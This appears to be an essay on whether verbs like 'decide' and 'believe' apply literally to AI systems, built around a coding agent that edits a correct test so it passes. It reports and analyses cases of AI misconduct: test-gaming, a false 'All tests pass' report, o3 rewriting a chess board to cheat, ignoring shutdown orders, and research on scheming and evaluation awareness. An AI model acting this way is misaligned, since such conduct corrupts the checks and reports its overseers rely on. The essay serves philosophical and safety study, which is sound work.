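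A state can have a function that it rarely fulfils. In one of Millikan's examples, sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, although nearly all fail. So D can mean "dog" even on the reserve, where it is wrong for 180 of the 280 photographs. No theory that relies on how often the state is right can allow this.

Sprevak objects that evolution can fix the meaning of only some words. It may do so for "milk" and "danger", but it is unclear how it could for "herbaceous border" or "wicket keeper". The objection is weaker for a trained network, because training takes the place of evolution and a language model's training texts include a lot of writing about cricket.

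The history may still leave several answers open. If the people who labelled the photographs had mistaken 30 foxes for dogs, training would have favoured a D that responds to those foxes too. D's function might then be to pick out whatever these people call a dog. Feser reports a similar objection from the philosopher Jeff Buechner, who says that for any program natural selection might have given us, another has equal survival value.

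For the agent that changed 108 to 118, the answer depends on its training. If training penalised it for editing correct tests, the state that led to the edit plausibly has the function of carrying information about which tests are out of date, and it misrepresented this one. If every failing test in training was out of date, nothing in its training history supports saying that the state represents a test as "out of date" rather than as "disagrees with the program".

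### Can a component have a function that nobody chose?

Engineers don't design the parts of a neural network that respond to dogs or to out-of-date tests. Those parts develop during training, often without anybody knowing about them. Several philosophers think that training nevertheless gives them functions, much as natural selection gives functions to organs. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that the functions that matter come from deployment instead. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's history.)

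According to this paper, an AI system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of the chatbot's functions, even if developers trained it only to predict the next token. Anything a component does that contributes to the whole system's function is then one of the component's functions.

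C. Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of such networks can't get functions from anybody's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The conference paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but the paper argues that the minerals still had the function of forming these structures, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

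The example makes it plausible that a part can have a function that nobody knows about. It helps less with content, because the minerals aren't about anything. To get from function to content, we have to say that a component contributes by carrying information about one thing rather than another. In the runs where the coding agent repairs a test correctly, its inner state may carry the information both that two figures disagree and that the test is out of date. Experiments can help show whether the agent can tell an out-of-date test from faulty software. If it can, some state in it has to carry more than the disagreement. If no state does, then the edit to 118 wasn't a failure of any component. Each part did what it normally does, and the agent as a whole was badly suited to the job.

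According to the paper, a theory of functions should imply that components can malfunction and that they can misrepresent, and it should fit the purposes of the researchers who study networks. The paper grants that functions from training also meet the first two requirements, but argues that only deployment functions meet the third, because these researchers mostly want to predict and fix failures in the tasks we now use models for. This seems right about much of their work. However, some researchers want to know what a model learned during training because it may affect what the model does in unfamiliar situations, and for them the training history may matter more.

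If deployment determines content, the content can change while the network stays the same. One shop might use the coding agent to keep its tests accurate, and another might use an identical copy to make every test pass before a demonstration to investors. When both copies change 108 to 118, the first makes a mistake and the second does its job. We accept this easily for tools, since a paperclip used to reset a router isn't failing as a paperclip. It is stranger for beliefs, because we don't usually think that what a person believes depends on what others use that person for.

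### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property of its input, and turns them into tests that use probes.

1. Information. The activity carries information about the property, which researchers check by seeing whether a probe can read it off.
2. Use. The rest of the network uses that information. Researchers remove it, leave the activity otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model gets worse at its task.
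3. Misrepresentation. The activity could represent the property wrongly. Researchers alter it so that the rest of the network treats the input as having a different property.

The information test needs care because a powerful probe can learn a pattern of its own. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on the method, describes the usual control, in which researchers also train the probe on random labels and check that it does better on the real ones.

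Experiments already described meet these criteria to different degrees. Gekhman and colleagues' probe gave evidence that the model held information, but there is little sign that the model used it in cases where it never produced the answer the probe ranked first. The experiments on grammatical number also gave evidence of use, because erasing the information made the model worse at verb agreement. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The rest of the network processed Dallas as though it were in California, which is the kind of change Harding's misrepresentation test calls for.

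These interventions are causal, but calling the result a *mis*representation still requires a standard of correctness. "Sacramento" is wrong if the task is to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but it would be right if the task were to output whatever the California features promote. Harding's tests can show that a state plays the part a representation would play in a given task, but somebody or something still has to set the task.

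Passing all three tests also doesn't settle whether the "Texas" features are about Texas or about the word "Texas". The model receives only text, where facts about the place go together with facts about the word. The conference paper on deployment functions opens by asking whether activity in language models represents things like grapefruits and governments or only words and sentence structure. If functions come from training to predict text, the features may seem to be about words. The deployment view favours the place if people use the model to answer questions about geography. The same question arises for "figured out that the test was broken", which is about the test rather than the characters "expected 107, got 108".

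### Are functions causes?

Dretske defines information by how reliably one thing depends on another, so an engineer can use the concept and stay within causal terms. But information in this sense can't be false, so it doesn't allow for mistakes. Most accounts that do allow for them appeal to functions, and whether these accounts are still causal depends on where the functions come from.

Burgess notes that "function" can mean what something does or what it is for, and he compares the Jarvik artificial heart with a natural one. The inventor designed the artificial heart to pump blood, so that is what it is for. If the natural heart is merely a product of evolution, Burgess thinks we can say that it pumps blood but not that it is for pumping blood. On theories like Millikan's, an evolved heart can be for pumping blood, because what a heart is for is whatever past hearts did that explains why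 animals still have hearts.

That definition mentions only causes and effects, so someone who accepts it can say what a trained component is for without mentioning anybody's purposes. The paraphrase would be causal, but it would cover the past as well as the present. So nobody could tell from a network's weights alone what its states were about, and an exact duplicate that arose by accident would have no states about anything. These consequences count against the definition, but they aren't absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* observes that an object which carries out arithmetic by accident isn't thereby a calculator.

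It is less clear whether a history of causes supplies a standard for mistakes. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the labels, so that training rewards the classifier for calling dogs "not dog". When the classifier later calls a dog "not dog", it does what training rewarded, but the programmer will still say that it is wrong. Although we could insist that "dog" has changed its meaning for this classifier, the programmer's reaction suggests that when people call a machine's output a mistake, they often compare it with what somebody wanted, whatever the machine's history.

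Deployment functions fit this reaction better, but they are not causal in the required sense, because they depend on what people intend. Lynne Rudder Baker argues in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that malfunctions are part of reality and not just of our concepts, because having an intended function is part of what it is to be an artefact, such as a telephone. If so, it can be a plain fact that an agent has malfunctioned. But because that fact involves somebody's intentions, we still have to state it in intentional vocabulary.

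Some engineers may not mind mentioning intentions, since the intentions are theirs and not the agent's. They can describe the run in which the agent changed 108 to 118 by saying, "We use the agent to keep our tests accurate, and the state that normally marks an out-of-date test occurred although this test was right." This description counts the edit as a mistake without crediting the agent with a mind, but it relies on what the engineers use the agent for.

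## Are these verbs literal, figurative or technical when they are said of machines?

An engineer who fails to restate "the agent decided to repair the test" in behavioural or causal terms may still say, "I don't mean 'decided' literally." That doesn't explain what the word does mean here. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), raises the same problem about "know", "think" and "understand". These words are hard to avoid when we talk about AI, even if we deny using them in the same sense as we do for people.

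Philosophers have proposed at least five ways to take these verbs and disagree about whether the engineer's sentence is true. The table assumes that the agent did everything the engineer would hope for, including leaving correct tests alone in other runs.

| How to take "decided" | Is "the agent decided to repair the test" true? |
|---|---|
| Literally | It is true or false in the same sense as it would be of a person |
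| As a misuse of words | It is neither true nor false |
| As short for "as if" | It is false, though "it acted as if it had decided" may be true |
| In a weakened sense ("sorta") | It is true to some degree |
| As part of a pretence | It is false, but correct within the pretence |

### Literal does not mean true

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who report how confident a language model is generally mean it literally. Researchers may measure this confidence by asking the model how sure it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, by asking it 100 times who directed the film and counting how often it answers "David Fincher", or by looking up the probability it gives to "True" when the prompt says that he directed it.

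The sentences that report the results look like descriptions of the model's confidence, which is some reason to read them that way. The measurements are another reason, because people who support a claim with experiments presumably think there is a fact to discover.

Keeling and Street then reject the two most obvious alternatives. The first is that "the model is 95 per cent confident" is short for the probability the model gives to the next token. But the researchers' claims are about who directed a film, not about which word follows which. The second is that the researchers only want useful numbers, such as calibrated estimates, where 80 per cent of the statements the model rates at 80 per cent are true. But many of these researchers say they want models to be honest about their internal states, and some point out that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.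 That worry makes sense only if the model's real confidence might differ from the confidence it reports.

A literal claim can still be false. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have degrees of confidence, the usual ways of measuring them may be unreliable. Scientists who speak literally of a model's confidence may therefore be claiming more than they can show.

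Grzankowski and colleagues rely on this argument when they recommend reading mental language about models literally until someone offers a better account. Only part of it applies to the engineer, whose sentence also looks like a description and who could cite evidence for it. But the point about honesty depends on what those scientists say they are trying to do, and someone who only wants an accurate tax test may have no such goal. Keeling and Street themselves allow that some scientists may not mean their words literally.

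### Flies that make decisions

The philosopher Carrie Figdor defended a much broader literalism in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), which discusses scientific papers that describe fruit flies and plants as making decisions, neurons as having preferences and bacteria as conversing. In *1. The Problem*, the first of four blog posts about the book, she argues that these verbs are literal and refer to the same thing in flies as in people. She thinks psychology is changing as chemistry did with the periodic table, which gave chemists objective criteria for what counts as a given substance. In her view, psychologists are now finding criteria for which the human case is one example and not the standard.

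Mathematical models can supply such criteria. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe quick choices between two options, and Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, mentions that the behaviour of fruit flies fits it too. In the model, evidence builds up as a running total that starts at 0. The total moves towards the right option at an average speed *v*, while random noise of size *σ* pushes it to and fro. The person or fly chooses the right option if the total reaches *a* first, and the wrong one if it reaches −*a* first. This gives:

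Chance of the right choice = 1/(1 + e^(−2*va*/*σ*²))

Average time to choose = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*va*/*σ*²)

With *a* and *σ* both set to 1, clear evidence (*v* = 1) leads to the right choice 88 per cent of the time, in 0.76 seconds on average. Weaker evidence (*v* = 0.5) lowers accuracy to 73 per cent and raises the average time to 0.92 seconds. When flies and people both show this pattern, a literalist can say that they are doing the same thing.

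Figdor's best argument, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, is an analogy with vision. A mantis shrimp's eyes are very different from ours, but we don't use human eyesight as the standard for whether the shrimp really sees. Figdor wants us to treat deciding the same way. She claims that scientists who use such verbs are speaking literally, not that everything they say with them is true. She also expects science to drop some psychological terms, just as chemists found no place in the periodic table for orichalcum, a metal that ancient writers describe. For now she limits the literal uses to living things, but she thinks this limit is empirical and that advances in AI may well remove it.

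On this view, researchers would have to find out whether the coding agent decided to repair the test, but it is hard to say which similarities they should look for. A reviewer of *Pieces of Mind* objects that concentrating on similarities may hide as much as it reveals. The drift-diffusion model is a good example, because it describes how a choice comes about but not what the choice is for. It could fit an agent that aimed only to remove the error message just as well as one that aimed to make the test accurate. A good fit would therefore support "the agent chose the edit" more than "the agent decided to repair the test".

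### A misuse of words

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker complained about colleagues who write that the brain decides, believes or interprets. They argued that only the whole person or animal does these things. They thought it made no sense to say either that a brain decides or that it doesn't, so they weren't claiming that experiments had shown brains to be incapable of deciding.

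Someone could extend this complaint to machines, and the best argument for doing so starts from how we learn to use the verb "decide". We say that people have decided when they hesitated, weighed the options and made up their minds, and we know what it is for them to have second thoughts. If nothing a machine does counts as any of this, it is unclear what we would mean by saying that it decided. Smortchkova, in a review of *Pieces of Mind*, thinks that most of us would resist literal talk of a plant's awareness or a neuron's confidence for a similar reason. Plants and neurons lack the complexity of human agents, so applying these words to them can seem like a category mistake.

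The complaint about parts and wholes doesn't apply directly to the coding agent, which isn't part of an animal. It might apply to "the model decided", since the model is only one part of the agent. But Figdor doubts there is any general rule against ascribing the same activity to a whole and its parts. Both can rotate, for example.

Calling the engineer's sentence senseless raises a bigger problem. The engineer can say that this agent decided to repair the test, and that another agent, which changes the expected figure after every failure, didn't. Colleagues understand the difference and can test for it. If saying that an agent decided makes no sense, neither does denying it, yet the denial seems true of the second agent. A critic could reply that engineers have given the word "decided" a new use. That may be right, but then the sentence isn't a misuse, and we still need to know what the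 new use is.

### "As if"

On Searle's view, the engineer's sentence makes sense but is false. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasted his own thirst with the "thirst" of a lawn that needs watering. The lawn isn't thirsty, and we only describe it as if it were.

Searle's best argument for distinguishing between having aims and behaving as if one had them was that otherwise everything would have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were looking for the easiest way, so if such behaviour were enough, the water would have aims. An interpretivist can answer that gravity explains the water better, but the example shows that behaving as if one had aims is not enough by itself for having them.

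"As if" tells us little about what the engineer means, because almost anything behaves as if it had decided something, including the agent that changes the expected figure after every failure. To exclude that agent, the engineer would need the list that the behaviourists couldn't finish. Like Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief, "as if it had decided" also still contains a mental word, "decided". The phrase is useful as a warning against taking the verb too seriously, but the listener has to guess which conclusions to avoid.

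### "Sorta"

Dennett preferred to say that simple systems "sorta" believe and decide. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he compared this with the evolution of mammals. Mammals haven't always existed, yet it seems that every mammal must have had a mammal for a mother. The solution is to accept that some of their ancestors were sort of mammals, with no sharp line on either side. Dennett thought we should expect the same of minds. He also thought we could explain how a brain decides by dividing the work among simpler parts, which sorta decide, and dividing their work again until each part is so simple that a mechanism could do its job.

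This makes the engineer's sentence true to some degree. It also seems sensible to put the thermostat, the chess program and the coding agent at different points on a scale instead of looking for the exact point where deciding begins. But we would need to know what the scale measures. "It's sorta raining" is informative because we know what more and less rain are like. Deciding can vary in several ways at once. An agent might consider more alternatives than its user does but lose track of its aim sooner, and we can't tell from "it sorta decided" which of these the speaker has in mind.

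Figdor objects to treating human decisions as what Dennett called the "home" cases and all others as "derivative". She argues that this requires three scales to match: from full to weakened meanings of the word, from full to weakened versions of the ability, and from more to less complex things that have it. We would need a reason to put humans at the top that doesn't assume they are the standard. Mantis shrimp vision is different from ours rather than weaker, and the same might be true of how an AI agent chooses. Dennett could drop the ranking and keep the gradual differences, but then saying that an agent "sorta" decides would no longer imply that less is going on in it than in a person.

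### Playing along

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the outputs of existing chatbots are literally meaningless, but that we treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. This account of make-believe comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. An object can be a prop in such a game even if nobody made it for that purpose, as when an actor uses a banana as a dagger. We can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. If somebody tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you learn where it is by imagining Italy as a boot.

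According to Mallory, the sentence "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but we can still learn from it when the film starts. One way to explain this, which Mallory takes from Daniel Hoek and Stephen Yablo, is to drop the false assumption behind the sentence and work out what the sentence still contributes to answering the question the speakers are interested in. Here the assumption is that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, really makes statements, the question is when the film is on, and the answer is 8pm.

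Mallory's main argument is that make-believe best explains how people behave. Weizenbaum took his secretary's wish to be alone with his program as a sign of delusion. But she had watched him work on it for months. If she had believed it was a person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about private matters. More generally, either huge numbers of people wrongly believe that chatbots are agents, or they are playing along.

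People might also believe that chatbots are agents and be right, use the verbs in some other sense, or never have thought about it. Mallory accepts that some people are deceived, such as those who argue with a bot on Twitter without realising it is one. But an engineer who writes a report on a coding agent doesn't seem to be pretending. Mallory could reply that the pretence may be too familiar to notice. We "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and trust its "answer", though we don't think it knows what numerals are.

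Although Mallory's theory is mainly about what chatbots say, we can try the same method on "the agent decided to repair the test". If we want to know what happened to the test, we can drop the assumption that agents make decisions and conclude that the agent edited the test to agree with the tax rules. If we want to know whether we can let the agent work on the other tests, we need to be able to infer from the sentence what the agent would do with correct ones.

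So the plain fact that the engineer wants to convey may differ between conversations. This helps a deflationary speaker, who no longer needs a single paraphrase that fits every conversation. The engineer can answer a narrow question like the first by just stating the fact. But the second question is about what the agent will do in an open-ended range of cases, and to answer it in plain terms the engineer still has to describe the right dispositions or inner causes.

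### When a credit score is a decision

A speaker can also give the verb a technical sense. Figdor considers this the strongest alternative to literalism. In one version, "decide" refers only to behaviour when we apply it to non-humans. She objects that nobody has given a principled reason for treating humans differently. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on her book, replies that most of these uses just extend the words' existing senses, which may be behaviourist. "Decide" has an older sense that involves no mind, as in "A late goal decided the match", where it means something like "settled the outcome".

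The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to this sense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case was about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the actual decisions.

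EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards that can include the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The Court therefore had to determine whether SCHUFA had made a decision by calculating the score.

The law doesn't define "decision", but the Court pointed out that the law's preamble uses the word broadly. It also relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court held that if a score plays "a determining role" in this way, calculating it is itself a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that refusing credit was clearly a decision of the relevant kind, but that it was less clear whether a score was. The Court's reasons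 were partly practical. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know that logic.

This seems to be a thin sense that works for legal purposes. It depends on an automated calculation and its effects, not on what SCHUFA's computers believe or want. The legal conclusions based on it are also reasonable, since someone refused a loan because of a score has good reason to want the score explained, whether or not a mind produced it. The definition does use some intentional vocabulary, because it mentions bankers who rely on scores, but it doesn't attribute a mind to the machine.

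However, it isn't what we ordinarily mean by deciding. Suppose two agencies use the same formula and give somebody the same low score. One sells it to banks that refuse almost everyone with a low score, and the other to banks that hardly look at it. On the Court's reasoning, the first agency has made a decision about this person, and the second may well not have. But whether someone has decided something in the ordinary sense doesn't depend on what other people do about it afterwards.

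We could define a similar sense of "decide" for the coding agent, in which an edit is a decision if it settles what happens to the code. The same edit would then be a decision if the software accepted it automatically, and a suggestion if a reviewer often rejected such edits. This definition would help someone work out where to add a human check, but it wouldn't help them find out whether the agent leaves correct tests alone. It also doesn't capture the meaning of "decided to repair the test". A goal can decide a match, but it can't decide *to* win it, because the words after "to" give the aim of a decision and a definition by effects leaves the aim out.

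### How people talk about machines

If "decided" already has a thin sense when people apply it to machines, the way they speak should show it. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues at other universities, studied how often news writers use mental verbs with "AI" and "ChatGPT". They searched the News on the Web database, which contains over 20 billion words from news articles in 20 countries, for these two subjects with verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands" (Draisey 2026, *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*).

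News writers paired "AI" with these verbs less often than Aune and Mackiewicz had expected. They had expected a lot of humanising language, partly because earlier research had found it in how people talk about robots, and Aune called the result "the exact opposite" of what she had predicted. The pairings they did find were often not humanising in context. To use an invented example, "AI needs a lot of electricity" treats AI as a person no more than "the car needs petrol" does a car. "Learn" occurred often with "AI", but it can mean something different to specialists than to other readers. Mackiewicz therefore thinks researchers have to read each example in context as well as count them.

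The study is evidence that journalists use these verbs of AI less than many people assume. It is weaker evidence about engineers, because a search for "AI" and "ChatGPT" doesn't pick up "the agent decided". The researchers also point out that journalists have editors and style guides, which people on social media generally don't, and that some of their own students call ChatGPT "he".

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people mean such verbs literally. Their 513 participants in the United States each read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". He knew about the pollution in half the versions. Depending on the weather, the pollution then either made many people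 ill or did no harm.

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, wanted to, and did so intentionally. They then rated four statements: that he knew the groundwater would be polluted, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people only mean "knew" loosely when they say it of a robot, they should prefer the version in quotation marks or "had information" for the robot.

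Participants showed no such preference. Stuart and Kneer found no significant difference in how suitable they thought each wording was for the robot, the company and the employee. Overall, participants also ascribed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three. Stuart and Kneer don't discuss the results for the question about intention. The one exception was when Jarvis knew about the danger and people became ill. In that case, participants ascribed less knowledge to the robot than to the employee and blamed it less. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when somebody has been harmed, people may look for a human who is really responsible.

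The results are weaker evidence for a literal reading than they seem. In the story, participants were told that Jarvis knew, and that the robot could take its own decisions. Those who agreed that the robot knew may only have been going along with the story, as a fictionalist would expect, just as readers agree that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Participants may also have imagined a futuristic, humanlike robot, as Stuart and Kneer acknowledge. And a study can fail to find a significant difference even when a difference exists.

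Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought that evidence of how people commonly use words couldn't settle whether machines think. If it could, he wrote, a Gallup poll would give us the answer, which is absurd. He proposed replacing the question with one about how well a machine could do in his imitation game, but he didn't claim that the two questions meant the same.

Later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, however, Turing predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The participants who said that a robot knew about the pollution fit this prediction fairly well. But more than 25 years after Turing's date, an engineer who says that an agent figured something out may still expect a colleague to ask whether it really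 did. Mackiewicz and Aune got the idea for their study at a conference where speakers advised teachers not to humanise AI.

Turing's prediction also combines two different changes. People may stretch a word's meaning, as they did when they went on saying that ships "sail" after steam engines replaced the sails. If "decide" has changed in this way, a deflationary speaker may be right about what it now means when we use it of machines. Or people may keep the old meaning and change their minds about what machines can do, in which case they mean the word literally and could be wrong. Neither study can show which of these has happened, because someone who says that a robot "knew" might be doing either. Researchers could find out more by asking people what they think follows from such a statement, for instance whether an agent that "decided" to edit a test must have had a reason.

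## What do AI researchers gain and lose by writing in behavioural terms?

An engineer who can't translate "the agent figured out that the test was broken" into behavioural terms can still replace it, as Quine would advise, with a report of the commands and their results. Whether they should depends on what readers need the sentence for. Some AI researchers recommend this restraint, but others study questions that they can't state without mental words, such as whether a model deceives its users.

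### A program called UNDERSTAND

In the 1970s, AI researchers often named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called these names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the main passage. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls his program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question until he proves otherwise, and may mislead himself more than anyone. McDermott said the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see if he can convince himself or anyone else that it "implements some part of understanding".

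McDermott tells the researcher to argue for the claim without help from the name, not to give up the claim. The functional definition of "detecting that the test is out of date" already follows this advice. We could have called the state G0034 instead of *d*, because the claim consists entirely of the five lines about the state's causes and effects.

Researchers label the features and probes they find in language models, though nobody writes a loop called UNDERSTAND into one. Lindsey and colleagues tested their label "Texas" by suppressing the features it referred to, which is roughly what McDermott asked for.

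Mitchell extends his complaint to the names of tests. After programs scored higher than people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", one headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. According to Mitchell, the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill.

Mitchell also answers the defence that mental words are just shorthand. One of her examples is a researcher's remark that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only "thought it would win" towards the end of a game. She accepts that the scientists know AlphaGo has no humanlike thoughts, but argues that such shorthand can mislead the public and can influence how experts think about their systems without their noticing. The headlines are good evidence that it can mislead the public. Her evidence about its influence on experts is weaker, because quotations of how they talk don't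 show what they conclude.

AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning, so in this case the researcher could have said that the estimate was low until late in the game. That wording is as short as the original and gives a listener almost all the same information.

### What a language model may "encode"

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommends that researchers repeatedly step back and recall how these systems work. Suppose someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says that the person really asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of public text, even though they seem to have asked who first walked on the Moon. He warns against confusing knowledge of which words tend to follow others with knowledge of facts. Even if a model "knows"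 that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", it makes no sense to say that it knows *that* twinkle twinkle little.

In "Talking About Large Language Models", Murray Shanahan accepts saying that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does. These verbs suit general knowledge, such as how sales tax works, but they can't replace "figured out", because an encyclopaedia can contain the tax rules without figuring out that a shop's test is out of date.

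Shanahan doesn't object to all shorthand. Saying that a phone thinks we're in the car park is harmless, because nobody takes it seriously enough to tell a device to try harder. The line between shorthand and literal description is less clear with language models, because people who take the shorthand literally and tell a model to "think step by step" can get better answers.

Shanahan's rewording has the same weakness as "it only predicts the next token", since it fits whatever the agent does. His broader advice is more useful. He distinguishes the bare model from the system around it, and he withholds "belief" from a simple question-answering system partly because it has nothing outside itself to check its words against. The coding agent does have such a check, because it runs the tests after its edit and receives the result. Anyone who follows his advice and describes how the agent works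 will mention this, and may end up with a better case for the mental verb than they started with. Shanahan explicitly leaves open the possibility that some system based on a language model could deserve such descriptions.

### The chimp and the swan

In AI safety research, "scheming" means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users don't want it to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned to use 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but she might just have been signing that there was water and that there was a bird.

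The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange, which suggested that he was signing more or less at random until he got what he wanted.

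Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has some of the same faults. In their view, it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and is unclear about what would count as evidence. They ask researchers to correct these faults and to avoid mental language that the results don't justify. They don't want to ban mental language completely, and they accept that it may be reasonable to infer mental states from behaviour that suggests them.

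*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* reports that models did better than chance when asked whether transcripts of conversations came from tests. Summerfield and colleagues object that saying the models know they are being evaluated is like saying that a network trained to sort photographs knows whether its own computer is indoors. A more careful report would say that the models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The difference matters because people who rely on safety tests need to know whether a model behaves differently when it is itself being tested, and the transcripts can't show that.

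A behavioural description can also be alarming enough without mental terms. In a study of chess, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim that it often cheats. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating if the model might have intended them to confuse its opponent. These moves are weaker evidence than the attempts to rewrite the board, because a bad move would look the same.

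However, the ape researchers' main problem wasn't their vocabulary. Writing "produced the signs for water and bird" instead of "said" would have been more accurate, but they would still have needed Terrace's recordings to discover the prompting. Careful wording helps mainly by making it obvious which explanations nobody has ruled out.

The ordinary explanations that Summerfield and colleagues prefer also use intentional rather than behavioural terms, though they credit the model with less than scheming does. They suggest that a model accused of scheming may be following instructions, playing a role, or making an inadvertent factual error. An output follows an instruction only if it fits what the instruction means, and an error is inadvertent only if the system didn't intend it. These explanations also lead to predictions. Summerfield and colleagues say that a model told to finish its task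 at all costs may sometimes ignore an order to shut down just because it is wavering between the two instructions. If so, it should waver in the same way between two instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it always obeyed the order about dessert and ignored only the order to shut down, that would be evidence against the explanation.

### Why a deception researcher can't avoid "believe"

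In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss how to build a tool that detects when an AI system is strategically deceiving someone, meaning that it is trying to give them a false belief to achieve something. To test such a tool, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of these, because the labels depend on what the model believes and wants.

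A language model's beliefs are difficult to identify because its context can change them, or at least appear to. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. But when they gave it roles from a set of honesty tests and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to saying that it came from Google. They conclude that the first prompt may really have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

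We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and use that to work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so Geach's circle becomes a practical problem. And if a model only converses, we can't compare what it says with what it does, as we can with a person who claims to trust a bridge but won't cross it.

Smith and colleagues adopt a practical form of interpretivism, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. They accept that an inner representation might be enough for a belief, but they don't require one.

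This definition relies on behaviour, but not in a way that helps someone who wants to drop mental words. It covers what the system would do in situations nobody has tried, so a record of its outputs doesn't settle whether it has the belief. And, as with Dennett's intentional stance, anyone who makes the predictions still has to use mental words.

Smith and colleagues consider avoiding mental words entirely. Researchers could make it more or less obvious that a prompt is a test, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Or they could try to detect false statements, whatever the model believes. Smith and colleagues think this approach may be promising in practice, and perhaps more fruitful than using mental words. But it wouldn't detect deception, because calling a system deceptive already ascribes beliefs and aims to it.

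### "Deceived" and "was mistaken"

Suppose that the coding agent finishes a job by reporting "All tests pass", although one test still fails. This could have happened in several ways:

- The software cut off the end of the printout, and the agent took the tests to have passed.
- The agent had the full printout, and sent the report so that the user would accept the work.
- Training had made the agent end every job with this sentence, whatever the printout contained.
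- The user had asked for an invented report to use in a training course.

The agent's output is the same in every case. In the first, the agent was mistaken, and in the second, it tried to deceive the user. In the third, it resembles a stick insect, Smith and colleagues' example of something that misleads without intending to. In the last, it wrote fiction. "Deceived" also implies that the attempt worked. If the user reran the tests and never believed the report, the agent didn't deceive them. So even with a behavioural definition of the agent's part, researchers would still have to mention the user's belief.

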